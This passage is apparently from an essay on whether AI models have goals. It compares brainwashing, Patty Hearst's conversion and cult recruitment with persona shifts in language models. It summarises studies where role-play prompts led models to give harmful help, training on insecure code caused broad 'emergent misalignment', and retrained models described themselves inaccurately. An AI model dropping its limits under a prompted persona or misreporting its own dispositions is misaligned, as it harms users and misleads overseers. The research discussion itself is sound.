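Recruitment without imprisonment also fails with most people. The sociologist Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended residential workshops run by the Unification Church in Britain in 1979. Around 90 per cent did not join, and most of those who did left within two years, so at most about one in 20 of those who attended were still members after that time.

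The best-known apparent conversion is that of Patty Hearst, a 19-year-old student. A small armed group, the Symbionese Liberation Army, kidnapped her in February 1974. Her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks and threatened and abused her. After 58 days, they released a tape on which she said she had joined them under the name Tania. She took part in a bank robbery less than two weeks later, and the next month she fired a gun to help two members escape from a shop. When police arrested her in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla". She later rejected the group and said she had acted out of fear.

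#### The dispute over brainwashing

The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950, and many people took it to mean a technique that could overcome anyone's will. The psychologist Margaret Singer later argued that some new religions used a subtler form of coercive persuasion. In 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association declined to accept a report by a task force she led because it lacked scientific rigour.

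Barker's figures are strong evidence against an irresistible recruitment technique. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki replied that brainwashing happens after people join, by making it emotionally very hard for them to leave. The high turnover among Barker's recruits suggests that this often fails too, but it doesn't show that it never works. The two sides disagree about whether converts acquired their goals freely, but neither has to deny that converts have goals.

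### Five points of comparison

#### Time needed

Lifton's prisoners were under pressure for months or years, and Hearst's change took about two months. A prompt can change a model's persona in seconds. Adult personality normally changes slowly. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined 152 studies and found that the correlation between people's scores on personality tests taken about seven years apart rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.64 at age 30 and 0.74 after 50. A later analysis of therapy and similar programmes found that traits changed by about 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. Clock time exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a page of text is a much larger share of a model's information about its situation than a day's talk is of a prisoner's, but the difference is still very large.

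#### Proportion who change

At least 65 per cent of responses to hostile prompts were harmful, while about one prisoner in 200 refused to go home. These figures measure different things, because researchers chose prompts that were likely to work and counted responses rather than models. Playing a role on request is also closer to collaboration than to conversion, and most people would play a murderer in a drama class. But an amateur actor doesn't give the audience working instructions for a crime, whereas playing a role often removed the models' limits on giving real help with harmful acts.

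#### Depth

A conversion is deep if it affects conduct that nobody asked for. Most Korean War collaborators did no more than their captors demanded, but Hearst fired her gun while alone in a van across the street, when she could have driven away. Emergent misalignment is deep because training on code changed answers on unrelated subjects. A persona set by a prompt can also affect answers beyond its original purpose. When Lu and colleagues gave models a role and then asked an unrelated harmful question, the rate of harmful answers rose with the model's distance from the Assistant persona (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though both roles were about equally far from the Assistant.

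#### Reversibility

A prompted persona disappears when a new conversation starts. The effects of training last until someone trains the model again, though a small amount of retraining may be enough to reverse them. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and reduced its malicious answers to 0.1 per cent by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5 per cent, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code.

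In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on good and bad financial advice. The model at first seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched their lengths. Most of Lifton's Westerners and most of Barker's recruits drifted back without retraining once they were living among other people, whereas a model's weights don't drift back by themselves.

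#### Memory and objection

A convert remembers her earlier beliefs. She can resist pressure to change them, and later she can explain what changed her mind and regret the change. A model whose persona shifts during a conversation can still read what it wrote earlier, which gives it some opportunity to do the same. A retrained model has no record of what it wrote before retraining unless someone supplies one.

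Some retrained models also describe themselves inaccurately. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad answer. The versions trained on risky finance, extreme sports and bad medical advice described themselves as more like a misaligned AI than an aligned one in at least 96 per cent of trials. Those trained on insecure code, security and legal advice always described themselves as more like the aligned one, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 65 to 97 per cent of questions. When the insecure-code version had to pick out its own response from two, it chose correctly 97 per cent of the time if that response was harmless, but only 14 per cent of the time if it was very harmful.

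Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate reports need not come from self-knowledge, because a model playing a malicious AI would describe itself as malicious. People also misreport their motives, but someone who had joined an armed group would usually know they had. As for objecting to a change, Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, knew of no tests of whether models can reflect on their own goals and revise them.

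### Why the coerced and the converted still have goals

A prisoner who signs a false confession to avoid a beating wants to stay alive and get home. Those goals explain why he signs and why he takes back the confession once he is free. Coercion works only on someone who already wants something the captors can threaten.

Unlike coercion, a hostile prompt usually changes the character whose words the model is producing, without threatening anything the model was already pursuing. To treat the model as a coerced prisoner, we would need evidence of an aim that it keeps while playing the role. Wanting to play the chat game or please the user might be such an aim, but almost any reply would fit either. The coin experiment is better evidence because it concerns a specific preference, though it didn't test whether that preference persists under a hostile prompt.

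Converts are different because their goals may really have changed. We still credit them with goals because their new aims explain what they do over weeks and months. At Hearst's trial, the prosecution said she had joined the group willingly and the defence said she was trying to survive. Both sides explained her conduct by something she wanted. No one doubted that whichever goal she had was her own, since the same woman, with the same body and memories, had been a student in January and was robbing a bank in April. People can have goals even when their values change, because other things about them, such as their bodies and memories, persist.

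The first of these reasons applies to models. A persona that works steadily towards an outcome has that goal while the persona lasts, as Hearst did when she was Tania. The second reason applies only in part. A conversation or a set of notes gives an agent a continuing record, so we can say that the same agent had one aim and later another. The weights also persist, but they hold no memory of each conversation. The critic is therefore right that we shouldn't attribute the villain's or the tutor's values to the weights, but something in the conversation may still have a goal.

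How long a persona lasts also matters. If Hearst had changed sides every few minutes, depending on who had last spoken to her, saying which side she was on would have been of little use. The models in Lu and colleagues' study were closer to this than any convert, because their position depended so much on the latest message. But they stayed near their default throughout conversations about code, so their persona was fairly steady in the kind of work where an agent is most likely to be pursuing a goal.
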